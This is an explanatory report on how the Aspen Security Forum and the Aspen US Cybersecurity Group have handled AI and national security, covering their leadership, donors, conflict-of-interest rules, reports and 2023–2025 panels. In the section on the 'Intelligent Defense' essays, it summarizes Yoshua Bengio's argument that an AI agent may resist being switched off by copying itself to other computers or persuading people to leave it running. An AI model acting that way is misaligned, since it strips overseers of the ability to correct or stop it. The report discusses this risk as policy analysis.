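# The Aspen Security Forum and the Aspen US Cybersecurity Group on AI and national security

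## Who runs the Forum and the Cybersecurity Group

The Aspen Institute, founded in 1949, is an American non-profit organization with headquarters in Washington, D.C., and a campus in Aspen, Colorado. It mainly brings officials, executives, academics and journalists together to talk, in public or in private. Two of its programs work on security. The Aspen Strategy Group covers foreign policy and defense, and presents the Aspen Security Forum, a public conference held each July. Aspen Digital covers technology and information, and is home to the US Cybersecurity Group, a standing body of about 40 people, and the Aspen Cyber Summit, an annual conference.

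The programs differ in their leaders, members, donors and output. The Strategy Group mostly hosts discussions, through panels that anyone can watch, a private summer workshop, and unofficial talks with foreign counterparts. The Cybersecurity Group meets to agree on recommendations, which it publishes as reports for companies and government.

### The Aspen Strategy Group

The older program grew out of Cold War arms control. Paul Doty, an American strategist, started an annual meeting on the subject at the Institute in 1971. In 1984 three men turned it into the Aspen Strategy Group: William Perry, who later became secretary of defense; Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two presidents; and Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist. They agreed that the group would be nonpartisan and keep its own discussions off the record. The group still credits that arrangement for attracting senior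 former officials from both parties. Not everyone accepts the group's claim to neutrality. The Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the July 2025 Forum over what its spokesman described as a clash of values, as Axios reported in *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025).

The Summer Workshop, where members and invited experts spend several days on one theme, is off the record. At the fortieth, in July 2024, more than fifty people discussed national security in the age of AI, according to Aspen Strategy Group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024). The 2026 workshop dealt with the Western Hemisphere. Outsiders see only the essays that come out of these meetings, so the Forum, where sessions are public, is a far better place to follow what the group's guests think about AI.

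The Forum has met since June 2010, and a smaller winter meeting, the DC Edition, now takes place in Washington. The Aspen Strategy Group has scheduled the next DC Edition for December 9, 2026, and the 2027 Forum for July 18 to 20 in Napa, California. Aspen Public Radio reported in *Aspen Security Forum will not return to Aspen in 2027* (2026) that the Forum is moving because Aspen's airport will close for six months of renovation, which would make travel hard for the senior officials who attend, and that it plans to return to Colorado in 2028. A third line of work, the Rising Leaders Program, trains younger people from government, industry, the military and the press.

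In the unofficial diplomacy called "Track II", well-connected people meet foreign counterparts when their governments find it hard to speak frankly. The Strategy Group began a dialogue with India in 2002, another with Brazil in 2014 and a transatlantic one in 2018. Its Chinese partner is the Communist Party's Party School, and their first meeting, in June 2013, had Xi Jinping's explicit endorsement, according to Aspen Strategy Group's *The U.S.-China Track II Dialogue*. The delegations met again in Beijing in December 2014, but then did not meet for almost nine years. They resumed in San Francisco in November 2023 and met in Beijing in April 2024.

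The group's co-chairs are Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush and now director of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, and Nicholas Burns, a Harvard professor and former ambassador to China. Burns succeeded Nye, who was still co-chair at the July 2024 Aspen Security Forum, when Burns was serving in Beijing. The handover probably took place that winter, since Burns's leadership profile on the group's website is dated February 4, 2025, two weeks after the change of administration in Washington (Aspen Strategy Group, 2025).

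Anja Manuel, a former diplomat, is executive director of both the Strategy Group and the Forum. Niamh King, who came from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and had earlier worked for Intel and the European Commission, is director of both. Manuel is also co-founder and principal of Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, a consultancy that helps US companies in foreign markets. A biography from Westmont (2025), a college in California, describes her as an adviser to chief executives in Silicon Valley and at the country's largest companies. Her partners are Rice, the former national security adviser Stephen Hadley and the former defense secretary Robert Gates. Gates is a member of the Strategy Group, so three of the firm's four named partners have roles in the group, and two of them lead it.

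### The US Cybersecurity Group

The Cyber Summit began in 2016, and the Cybersecurity Group followed in early 2018. The Aspen Institute's announcement of the group's launch is undated, but the job titles in it indicate the period. Rob Joyce was still the White House cybersecurity coordinator, a post he left that spring, and Apple's general counsel, who retired at the end of 2017, was already listed as a former one. The founders openly modeled the group on the Strategy Group and at first called it the "Cyber Strategy Group". The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation funded it. John Carlin, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, ran the Institute's cybersecurity program at the time.

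The Cybersecurity Group began with 35 members, who planned to meet three times a year. At IBM's headquarters in Armonk, New York, they chose three priorities: cooperation between government and companies during cyber operations, training a security workforce, and confidence in emerging technologies. AI was one of several items under the third priority, along with quantum computing and internet-connected devices. The members also committed to solutions that did not depend on new laws.

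The first three chairs were Will Hurd, a Republican congressman from Texas; Lisa Monaco, who had been Barack Obama's homeland security adviser; and Ginni Rometty, chief executive of IBM. By the summer of 2023 the chairs were Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, and Chris Krebs, the first director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. That August the Aspen Institute (2023) added Yasmin Green, chief executive of Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies, and Gary Steele, chief executive of the software company Splunk. Kemba Walden joined in February 2024, three months after leaving the White House as acting national cyber director. Aspen Digital's announcement, *U.S. & Global Cybersecurity Groups Announce New Leaders* (2024), listed Green, Krebs and Steele as her fellow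 chairs, so Clarke, the last chair who sat in Congress, had left by then.

Steele has since left too. In May 2026, Aspen Digital's *U.S. Cybersecurity Group* page listed Green, Krebs and Walden as chairs, along with 40 other members. The list is a good guide to who belongs to the group but a poor guide to where they work now. It still showed Krebs as an executive at the security company SentinelOne. He had left in April 2025 to fight a Justice Department investigation that President Trump had ordered into his time in government, as Axios reported in *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025). It also gave Monika Bickert's employer as "Facebook", which changed its name to Meta in 2021.

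With that caution, a count of the 40 members by employer runs roughly as follows:

| Type of employer | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 6 | Google (3), Apple, Facebook, Dell |
| Security and internet infrastructure firms | 6 | Cloudflare (2), Sophos, SentinelOne |
| Universities and research institutes | 7 | Stanford, Harvard, RAND |
| Defense and aerospace contractors | 3 | Boeing, RTX, Northrop Grumman |
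| Telecommunications, payments, credit data, retail | 5 | Verizon, Comcast, Mastercard |
| Investors and cyber insurers | 5 | Forgepoint Capital, Coalition |
| Others | 8 | PwC, Craig Newmark, *The New York Times* |

Seventeen of the original 35 were still members, including Green. Some of those who left had connected the group to the services most at risk from cyberattacks. The launch list included the chief executives of Duke Energy, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic. In 2026 nobody on the roster worked for a power company, a hospital or a maker of medical products, although defending critical infrastructure had become one of Aspen Digital's main themes. The roster also had no serving politicians, while the first group had two, Hurd and the Democratic congressman Adam Schiff.

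No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta both develop frontier models, and Google, with Green and three members, has more people in the group than any other employer. But the Google and Meta people work in threat intelligence, compliance, content policy and internet advocacy, and none of them builds AI models. The group's closest link to a specialist AI company is Joyce, who spoke at its first meeting as a White House official and is now a member. He serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to Aspen Strategy Group's *Rob Joyce* page. The Strategy Group has no one from an AI lab either. Its nearest equivalent is Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons and military software. Both programs invite AI companies to speak at their events, but the labs take part as guests and have no formal role in what the Cybersecurity Group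 recommends.

A sister body, the Global Cybersecurity Group, has brought together about 40 people from allied countries since 2022. Aspen Digital's staff supports both groups and the Summit, and its leadership changed almost completely in 2026. On April 6 Matt Altomare became its head of cybersecurity programs (Aspen Digital 2026). He had been an Air Force intelligence officer, a Pentagon adviser on US Cyber Command's plans and, most recently, chief of operations at CISA for threat hunting, the search for intruders already inside a network. Jeff Greene, who held the Aspen job from 2022 to 2024, left to run CISA's cybersecurity division. Such moves give the program close knowledge of how the government defends networks, but they also mean that the staff often assess the policies of former or future employers.

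Vivian Schiller, the founder of Aspen Digital, was still its executive director when Altomare arrived. She has since become chief executive of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. By November 2026, Aspen Digital's *Our Team* page listed Konstanze Frischen as acting executive director. Frischen had joined as managing director in August 2023 from Ashoka, an organization that backs social entrepreneurs. Dan Porterfield stepped down as president of the Aspen Institute on July 2, 2026, after eight years. The Aspen Institute (2026) chose Ángel Cabrera, president of the Georgia Institute of Technology, to succeed him from November 1. Maria Acebal was interim president during the July 2026 Forum, and Cabrera's start date was less than three weeks before the Cyber Summit on November 18.

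### Money and overlapping roles

The Aspen Strategy Group publishes the names of its supporters but not the amounts they give. In July 2026 it listed 22, including Bank of America, Chevron, McKinsey, Mastercard's philanthropic arm, the Rockefeller, Stanton and Walton Family foundations, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the US government. The rest were mostly wealthy individuals. The list included no AI developer or arms manufacturer, but an older one, Aspen Institute's *Aspen Strategy Group Supporters*, included both Microsoft and Lockheed Martin.

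Several donors also hold positions at the Institute or in the Strategy Group. Jane Harman, a former congresswoman and a donor, is a trustee of the Institute and a member of the Strategy Group, and she spoke at the 2024 Forum. Margot and Thomas Pritzker's foundation is a donor; she chairs the Institute's board, and he belongs to the Strategy Group. Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, is also a member, and her family's foundation is another donor. On the first day of the 2026 Forum, which the Strategy Group hosted, she discussed the state of the world with two other members, Rice and the former defense secretary Mark Esper, according to the program in Aspen Public Radio's *Tune in for Special Broadcasts from the 2026 Aspen Security Forum* (2026).

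Aspen Digital's summit shows the same pattern among its corporate sponsors. For the 2023 edition, the Aspen Institute (2023) thanked eight companies besides its media partner. Two of them, Google and Splunk, employed two of the Cybersecurity Group's four chairs at the time. PwC employed Sean Joyce, who had been a member since the Group's launch and spoke at the summit. Apple and the insurer Coalition had executives on the Group's roster by 2026. The investment firm Paladin Capital sponsored the event a few months before Walden, president of the Paladin Global Institute, became a chair.

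David Sanger, who covers the White House and national security for *The New York Times*, is the only person on both the Strategy Group's member list and the Cybersecurity Group's 2026 roster, and he has moderated sessions at the Forum. His job is to report on many of the people he meets there. Membership helps him get to know them over a long period and learn the subject well enough to ask better questions. It also commits him to private discussions that he cannot report, with people he may later have to question in front of an audience. Most of the moderators in the 2026 broadcasts also came from newsrooms, including NBC, *The Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*, but Sanger was the only working journalist on the Strategy Group's July 2026 list.

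The organizers' answer rests on two documents. Aspen Institute's *Statement of Standards* (2015, revised in 2021) applies to every program. Under it, the Institute discloses its donors and has the final say on topics and speakers, and funders may not "dictate or veto content or participants". The Institute also promises to draw on varied sources of income so that it doesn't depend too much on any one donor. These rules address crude influence, in which a sponsor buys a panel or blocks a critic, and the public record shows no case of this in either program. They offer less protection against subtler influence, because a sponsor whose own executive helps to chair the group can shape its work without a veto.

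The second document covers only the Strategy Group and the Forum. Aspen Strategy Group's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to disclose any actual, potential or apparent conflict and then to stay out of all conversations and decisions about the party concerned. Its examples are a consulting client whom the Forum might approach as a sponsor, a client who wants to speak or become a member, and a relative in the press who wants to take part. The first two match Manuel's situation exactly, which suggests that the policy was written with this problem in mind.

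The policy binds only employees. Rice, a partner in the same consultancy, is a co-chair and not on the staff, and the rules do not mention members, donors, speakers or moderators. Staff make their disclosures to the senior management team, which consists of the executive director, the director and the deputy director, so when Manuel herself has a conflict, her subordinates must decide without her. The policy does not require anyone to publish disclosures or recusals, so an outsider who sees a technology company on the Forum's stage cannot tell whether it is a client of Manuel's firm or whether she recused herself when her colleagues chose it.

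## 2023 and 2024: AI becomes a subject of its own

In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, one session title at the Aspen Security Forum mentioned artificial intelligence, along with misinformation. Two session titles mentioned AI in 2023, and two did in 2024. The table lists these sessions, which are taken from the Aspen Security Forum's *2022 Agenda* (2022), *Agenda* (2023) and *2024 Agenda* (2024).

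| Year | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A New Frontier: National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Misinformation | Eric Schmidt (National Security Commission on AI), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Senator Mark Warner |
| 2023 | The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence | Arati Prabhakar (White House), Kent Walker (Google), former senator Heidi Heitkamp, Anja Manuel |
| 2023 | Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence | Rob Joyce (National Security Agency), Brad Smith |
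| 2024 | AI Security Breakfast | Heather Adkins (Google), Bruce Andrews (Intel), Jason Clinton (Anthropic), J.R. Rao (IBM) |
| 2024 | Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI | Condoleezza Rice, Teresa Hutson (Microsoft), Anna Makanju (OpenAI) |

No employee of OpenAI or Anthropic was on the agenda in 2022 or 2023. In 2024 each company sent one, and neither worked on building models. Clinton ran Anthropic's security, and Makanju was a vice president for global affairs at OpenAI. Clinton spoke at a breakfast in Google's pavilion, where a Google vice president moderated. Aspen Digital's *Announcing First Round of Speakers for 2024 Aspen Cyber Summit* (2024) lists Becky Waite, OpenAI's head of global response, among the speakers for that autumn's summit.

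Many of the later disagreements had already appeared in July 2023, in the session that the Forum transcribed as *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, worried about risks to trust in democracy, to safety and security, to privacy and civil rights, and to jobs. She wanted every model to be safe and effective before release, whether a company sold access to it or gave it away. But she conceded that nobody had the tools to tell whether a model was safe, and called that "a bad place to be".

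Manuel thought regulation could start with the largest models. Training one cost $100 million or more, so a government could at least find the companies that did it and regulate them. She was close to despair about standards for the many smaller, cheaper models. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, thought rules should depend on how AI is used, since health care, finance and transport already had experienced regulators. Heitkamp blamed the media for frightening people and described generative AI as a further step from assistants such as Alexa. That comparison suited the chatbots of 2023 but doesn't help much with today's AI agents, which can work on a task for hours without supervision.

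### "Envisioning Cyber Futures with AI"

The US Cybersecurity Group took up the narrower question of whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and what organizations that buy AI tools could do about it. Its report, Aspen Digital's *Envisioning Cyber Futures with A.I* (2024), came out on January 9. The Global Cybersecurity Group collaborated on it, according to Nextgov's *Think tank report envisions a cyber 'good place' for AI* (2024).

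Besides the group's members, the report credits a working group of 22 people. Seven came from the FBI, three from CISA, three from the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman and two from Microsoft. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, praised the report in the press release from the Aspen Institute (2024), but her praise was not independent because her staff had helped prepare the report.

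The paper describes two futures, a "good place" where AI mostly helps defenders and a "bad place" where it mostly helps attackers, and works backwards from them to consider which choices would lead toward the first. Neither future includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason at least as well as a person.

In the good place, defensive software analyzes far more data than people could, detects unusual behavior and isolates an infected machine before the intruder can move to another. AI also finds flaws in old code and rewrites it in safer programming languages, and people can overrule it when the stakes are high. In the bad place, criminals with no coding skills can order malware made for a single victim. They ally with rogue states, which provide data and computing infrastructure and can use the criminals to hide their part in an attack. Because many companies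 depend on the same few AI vendors, one flaw can expose them all at once.

The good scenario depends on the weak assumption that criminals must train their own models. In it, defenders stay ahead because the best models need vast amounts of high-quality data, which only the largest organizations and most sophisticated states have, while criminals rely on stolen data of poorer quality. But criminals who can misuse someone else's model don't need to train one, and Prabhakar had told the Forum six months earlier that the technology was already proliferating.

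Much of the advice is ordinary security practice applied to AI. Organizations should keep better logs, write limits on the use of their data into contracts, and train staff to do the work themselves in case an AI tool fails. The most useful part is a set of questions for choosing which decisions to hand over to AI. People should stay in control where a mistake would be severe or irreversible, or where the task needs creative judgment. AI is better suited to frequent, repetitive decisions that must be made quickly.

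One recommendation, titled "Saying 'no' is OK", was that an organization should not use or build a tool whose foreseeable harms clearly exceed its benefits, or should at least make sure that it can control the tool. The group that gave this advice included executives from Google and Microsoft, which were selling AI tools. The boldest proposal was that governments should identify AI tools that could cause extreme harm, monitor their use, and consider acquiring the intellectual property so that they could license it for lower-risk purposes only. The paper did not explain how this would work if an owner refused to sell.

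Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar and member of the group, supported the report in *Putting Good and Bad in Context* (2024), but he called its recommendations "mostly aspirational" and pointed out that what counts as a good or bad place depends on context.

Aspen Digital held a launch event in Washington on January 16. The speakers included Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI; George Barnes, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) until 2023; Amanda Walker, a senior engineering director at Google; and Jane Horvath, formerly Apple's chief privacy officer. Aspen Digital asked them where events were heading between the two extremes and how organizations could influence the outcome. Two other speakers, both group members, had already given their views in the press release. Jonathan Welburn, a researcher at RAND, thought AI could remove attackers' long-held advantage.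 Bobbie Stempfley of Dell expected adversaries to respond to each advance with innovations of their own, and warned against neglecting basic security.

### The morning of the CrowdStrike outage

The 2024 Forum gave much of its attention to AI and elections. In her letter to participants, Manuel noted that more than four billion people could vote that year. Two of her eight questions for the meeting concerned AI: how to limit AI-generated content meant to mislead voters, and how to use AI in cyber defense and weapons without an arms race. On the last day, July 19, discussion turned to a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, that had disabled computers around the world, grounded flights and locked at least one Forum moderator out of his hotel room.

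Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, had been dealing with the outage since the White House Situation Room called her at 4 a.m. Later that morning she joined Walker, Mastercard executive Jon Huntsman and Jeremy Fleming, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, for the session transcribed in the Aspen Security Forum's *Securing Trust in the Global Digital Economy* (2024).

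Neuberger spoke mainly about resilience and crime. She mentioned AI, a subject she came back to in 2026, only briefly near the end, when she said it could help government and companies build more secure systems. Governments and companies had spent years strengthening their defenses, and now a security company had caused the failure. She wanted them to consider the risks of depending on so few suppliers. The Cybersecurity Group had the same concern about AI vendors in January. She said American victims had paid $1.3 billion in ransoms in 2023 and that every payment encouraged the next attack. She also announced sanctions that day against two people in Russia for attacks on US infrastructure.

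Fleming was more worried about ordinary criminals than about hostile states. Online fraud had become the crime people in Britain were most likely to suffer, he said, and the authorities were poor at pursuing it or punishing offenders. He and Neuberger agreed that deterrence in cyberspace was not working. He thought people overused the term "AI", and recalled GCHQ staff telling him, with some exaggeration, that they were still using algorithms from Alan Turing's day. He judged that AI still favored defense over offense, but expected to worry more once the next generation of tools could act on their own. Such tools are now in wide use, so his judgment applies only to the AI of 2024.

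Walker was the most hopeful. He thought AI could reverse the advantage attackers have from needing to succeed only once, by finding and repairing flaws in software. The day before, Google and other companies had announced a Coalition for Secure AI to share security practices. Walker gave no figures for the defensive gains, and his company sells security products, so his optimism needed more support than he offered. He also put America's lead over China at "months, not years". He returned to the Forum's stage a year later for *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025).

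### "Intelligent Defense"

The Aspen Strategy Group's private workshop on AI opened the same day. The group says the sessions covered AI's energy needs, military purchasing and unmanned weapons. On October 16 it published fifteen essays and op-eds by participants as *Intelligent Defense: Navigating National Security in the Age of AI* (2024). The previous autumn's collection, *Rapid Technological Change and Its Impact on U.S. National Security Strategy* (2023), had dealt with new technology in general. Several of the 2024 pieces are about how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could use AI. Four others differ sharply over how much control governments should have over its development.

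The most alarmed writer was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio (2024) began with AI that can do AI research. A lab would need tens of thousands of chips to train such a system, but could then run enough copies at once to equal hundreds of thousands of extra researchers. He said AI might then go from human level to superintelligence in a few months to a few years. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading labs, though this does not show how quickly the later steps would follow.

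Bengio saw four dangers: adversaries could use AI to attack, persuasive AI could damage democracy, whoever controlled the first superintelligence could put themselves above the law, and people could lose control of it. The last could happen even if nobody designed a hostile machine, because a system can pursue almost any long-term goal better if it keeps running. An AI agent may therefore resist being switched off, for example by copying itself to other computers or trying to persuade people to leave it alone.

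Bengio's main policy point was that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. If a country rushes to build AGI before its adversaries, it may feel safer from them, but it takes less care and concentrates more power, so the other dangers grow. He called this "a race where everyone could lose". He proposed much more safety research and close government oversight, perhaps with the most advanced work done in partnership with companies under secure government supervision. He also wanted treaties, but nobody could yet check whether a country was obeying one, so he urged governments to develop verification methods early, including controls built into chips.

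Graham Allison, a Harvard specialist on nuclear strategy, was much less sure what anyone could know. After 50 pages of workshop notes, Allison (2024) concluded in *The National Insecurity of AI* that no one knew how likely the extreme risks were or what to do about them. He took competition with China as given and reported that American security experts almost unanimously agreed the United States must lead. He still favored exploring arms control with China. The United States and the Soviet Union were mortal enemies, but they found shared interests in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and preventing unauthorized launches.

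Allison acknowledged the comparison's main weakness, which is that governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and employ the people who understand it best. He dismissed proposals to nationalize the AI companies as "sheer fantasy" and expected Washington, barring a catastrophe, to restrain AI no better than it had restrained social media. Bengio also thought nationalization unlikely but believed governments could and should take more control. Allison's history shows that bitter rivals can make agreements, but it does not solve Bengio's problem of verification, because inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can check what a company is training in a data center.

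*AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity* (Walker, 2024) presented AI mainly as an advantage that democracies could waste through bad regulation, and did not discuss losing control of it. Walker asked for rules that were consistent between countries, proportionate to the risk, and aimed at what AI systems produce rather than the computer science behind them. He wanted each existing agency to handle AI in its own field, with technical help from a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead of a single AI agency. He also wanted businesses that deploy AI, and their users, to be liable for misuse within their control. This approach is sensible for a biased lending program, which a banking regulator can recognize. It works less well for the dangers Bengio described, where waiting for the harm may mean acting too late, and it would leave developers such as Google with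 fewer obligations than Bengio wanted.

Manuel's position was between theirs. In *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, an op-ed posted online by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, she compared AI to medicine, where governments gradually introduced safety laws and agencies after dishonest sellers of unsafe drugs killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. She wanted compulsory tests for the largest models only, which fits the distinction she had drawn on stage in 2023. When the collection came out, she said in Aspen Strategy Group's *The New Battlefield; AI and the Future of Global Warfare* (2024) that the country could both innovate and regulate responsibly.

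Support for testing grew slowly. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 encouraged companies to share models with government auditors but did not require it, as Insurance Business reported in *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for independent audits and for the government to have legal power to block the release of dangerous models. According to Marcus in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, also supports safety tests before release. Walker's essay had not asked for such tests.

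### Advice to a new administration

The US Cybersecurity Group also wrote recommendations for the administration that took office in January 2025. Aspen Digital summarizes them as five priorities: show leadership on cybersecurity and prepare for immediate response; align and simplify regulations; work with companies to protect critical infrastructure and hold attackers accountable; keep developing ways to measure progress; and communicate better about cybersecurity. None of the five is about AI, although the group had published a report on AI and cybersecurity a year earlier.

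There is no evidence that the administration acted on any of the group's requests because the group had made them. A link would be hard to prove, since most administrations would say they favor simpler rules and cooperation with business. The group's most concrete offer was a series of introductory sessions in which industry leaders would teach new officials about the state of cybersecurity and the powers and limits of their own departments. The sessions could save new officials months of learning, but they would also let companies whose executives were asking for simpler regulation explain the government's powers over business to the people about to use them.

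## 2025: AI companies on stage and the Pentagon's withdrawal

On Monday, July 14, 2025, the day before the Aspen Security Forum opened, the Defense Department withdrew its speakers. Its press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, told the website Just the News that the event promoted "the evil of globalism" and hatred of the president. She said the department would not legitimize an organization that had invited the "architects of chaos abroad and failure at home", meaning former officials. Axios reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared the site's headline with the comment "Correct". In these statements, neither Wilson nor Hegseth objected to a particular session or remark.

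The organizers replied that they had welcomed senior officials of both parties for more than a decade and had invited several cabinet-level members of the Trump administration that year. "Our invitations remain open," they added. The complaint about former officials had some basis, since the Forum relies heavily on them. But those former officials included people from the first Trump administration, such as former defense secretary Mark Esper, as well as Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser.

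The Forum lost at least nine speakers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon yanks speakers from Aspen Security Forum, blasts its values* (2025). The two who mattered most for AI were Doug Beck, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, who ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. The withdrawn officials were to discuss AI and the use of commercial technology in war, among other subjects. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was to join a panel on the evolution of warfare, according to Jewish Insider's *Pentagon yanks officials from bipartisan Aspen forum* (2025).

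The Aspen Security Forum went ahead, and more than 700 people attended in person, according to its newsletter, *The Weekly Leaf* (2025). The Forum's *2025 Agenda* (2025) lists Chris Brose of Anduril, the head of the intelligence company Strider Technologies, and a Stanford academic as the panel on commercial technology for war. The speakers on "Building the Arsenal of Innovation" ran two technology companies, Pryon and HawkEye 360. The only serving member of the administration on the agenda was Adam Boehler, the envoy for hostages. The audience therefore heard from companies that wanted to sell to the military, but from no serving official who could say which products worked and which had failed.

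### Anthropic and OpenAI on July 17

The Pentagon's absence was most noticeable on July 17, when Anthropic and OpenAI shared a panel on AI and national security. The department had just awarded contracts to both companies and to other AI developers, including Google.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden. Katrina Mulligan worked for OpenAI's public-sector arm, OpenAI for Government. As in 2024, neither lab sent anyone who builds models. The third panelist was Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman who runs the Aspen Institute's program for members of Congress. The transcript is Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025).

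Chhabra described three contests with China: who has the most advanced models, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and who adopts AI fastest. He said the United States could win the first two and still face a "strategic surprise" if its military and intelligence agencies were slow to adopt AI. This is plausible, because a model that no soldier or analyst uses gives a country little military advantage. But it also makes buying frontier AI part of the competition with China, and his company sells frontier AI. He gave no example of slow adoption having already harmed the United States.

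Mulligan supported him by citing an Edelman survey. She said it found that between 30 and 40 percent of people trusted AI in the US and Britain, compared with between 70 and 80 percent in China and developing countries. She and the moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, inferred that Americans might be too scared to use the technology. People can also distrust a product because it makes mistakes, and public opinion is a poor guide to how quickly a defense ministry will buy it.

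Chhabra said China had added around 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in the previous year and the United States around 56. China was therefore building about seven times as fast, but the figures don't show how much of its new power goes to AI, and China needs electricity for many other things. He thought Republicans and Democrats could agree on faster permits for power plants, more financing for American data centers abroad, and export controls on China.

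Mulligan was more concerned about the government's knowledge of AI. She called it the first technology of such consequence in American history "being developed exclusively by the private sector". Electricity, one of her contrasting examples, is a poor contrast because private inventors and companies built the first American power networks. But she was right that officials needed to examine the most advanced models before release and had no routine way to do so. They saw a model early only when someone inside a company, such as Mulligan or Chhabra, decided that the national security community should hear about it. The executive order of June 2026 later encouraged early access.

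Both speakers praised the new contracts for being open-ended. Normally the Pentagon writes its requirements in private and then asks industry to meet them. This time, Mulligan said, it had admitted that it did not know what it needed from AI and had asked the labs to help work it out. "We have a better insight into what it should be doing than they do," she said. Chhabra agreed that there was no other way to do it. The labs know their models best, but the arrangement lets sellers help define what the Pentagon needs. The Pentagon was not there to give its view.

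AI was not yet available at every Defense Department workstation. Mulligan wanted it to be, because she expected the best ideas to come from people in uniform. Chhabra said adoption sped up when a senior commander began using AI and told everyone else to do the same. Both said the larger gains would come from redesigning work rather than from giving people a chatbot.

Mulligan and Chhabra put different weight on combat. OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT Agent that day, and Mulligan hoped AI agents would be the tipping point for adoption. Chhabra immediately raised how agents might be used in war, which he thought the labs and the Pentagon had not considered enough. When Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* asked for specifics, he mentioned teams of agents operating in cyberspace. Mulligan advised against starting with the battlefield because she thought the stakes were too high without more testing.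 She would begin with military health care, for example by studying traumatic brain injury. She said mass surveillance and removing humans from critical decisions were things "we aren't in the business of doing right now", and added that she did not know what the future would hold.

Later, after Collins asked whether AI could help the Pentagon pass an audit, Mulligan said that the biggest risk from AI was "keeping on doing things the same way". That is a good argument for accounting, where the old methods are slow and a mistake can usually be corrected, but a much weaker one for weapons, where she had just recommended delay. She also said that when she joined OpenAI a year and a half earlier, people in her position talked almost entirely about risk, and that the conversation had since moved toward opportunity. The panel itself supports her account, since most warnings about AI itself came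 from the audience.

Dent wanted Congress to appoint a commission like the one that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, but "before there's a disaster". Industry leaders and other experts would advise on how to regulate AI and which agency should do it. He had recently spent four days discussing AI with 22 members of Congress and saw no firm party positions yet, which made agreement possible. He also expected Congress to override state AI laws eventually, although the Senate had just removed a ten-year ban on state regulation from a budget bill. A commission could take advantage of the lack of firm positions, but it would take time, and his plan left the hardest choices to its members. The idea was not new, since Eric Schmidt had come to the 2022 Forum from the National Security Commission on AI.

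Emma Belcher, president of Ploughshares, which works to reduce nuclear threats, said recent studies had found that war games relying on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often, perhaps because of bias in the data or algorithms. She asked Mulligan to comment. Mulligan did not know the studies, but said OpenAI had hosted a war game in Aspen before the Forum that had not ended in nuclear use. She then turned to OpenAI's work with the US national laboratories, where its model runs on a classified supercomputer. She hoped the model would help scientists certify that old warheads still work, so that the country could continue to avoid nuclear tests.

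Her reply did not answer the question. One game cannot refute a finding about how often something happens, and she did not say whether AI or people had made the decisions in it. Checking whether a warhead works has little to do with whether a model would advise a president to use one. To answer properly, she needed to say how OpenAI's models behave in repeated simulated crises and whether the company would let a military use them for advice in a real one. Her earlier caution about the battlefield came closer to an answer, but a model used in a planning office can also push a crisis toward war.

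Another audience member asked who chooses the values in AI models. Mulligan said the companies did, without any real regulation or oversight. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, and she contrasted this with secrecy in China. Chhabra also favored transparency. Publication lets outsiders criticize a company's choices, but it gives them no power to change those choices and does not prove that a model follows the document.

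### Drones, China and safety tests on July 18

The next morning David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director now at the investment firm KKR, did not share Mulligan's hesitation about the battlefield. Ukraine's commander had told him that Ukrainian forces had used almost 7,000 drones in one day, according to the Aspen Security Forum transcript. People still steered most of them remotely, but Petraeus expected software to take over, partly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Ukrainian units were already getting around jamming by trailing fiber-optic cable behind their drones.

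People would then set the mission and the conditions for an attack but would no longer approve each step. Military writers call this moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Petraeus went further and said that in battles between unmanned systems humans might not be on the loop "all that much", with AI writing much of the software. He presented this as a forecast and did not discuss who would answer for a wrongful killing, or what might happen if two such systems misread each other. His evidence from Ukraine strongly supported the value of cheap drones in large numbers but was weaker on autonomy, because by his own account most of those drones still had human pilots.

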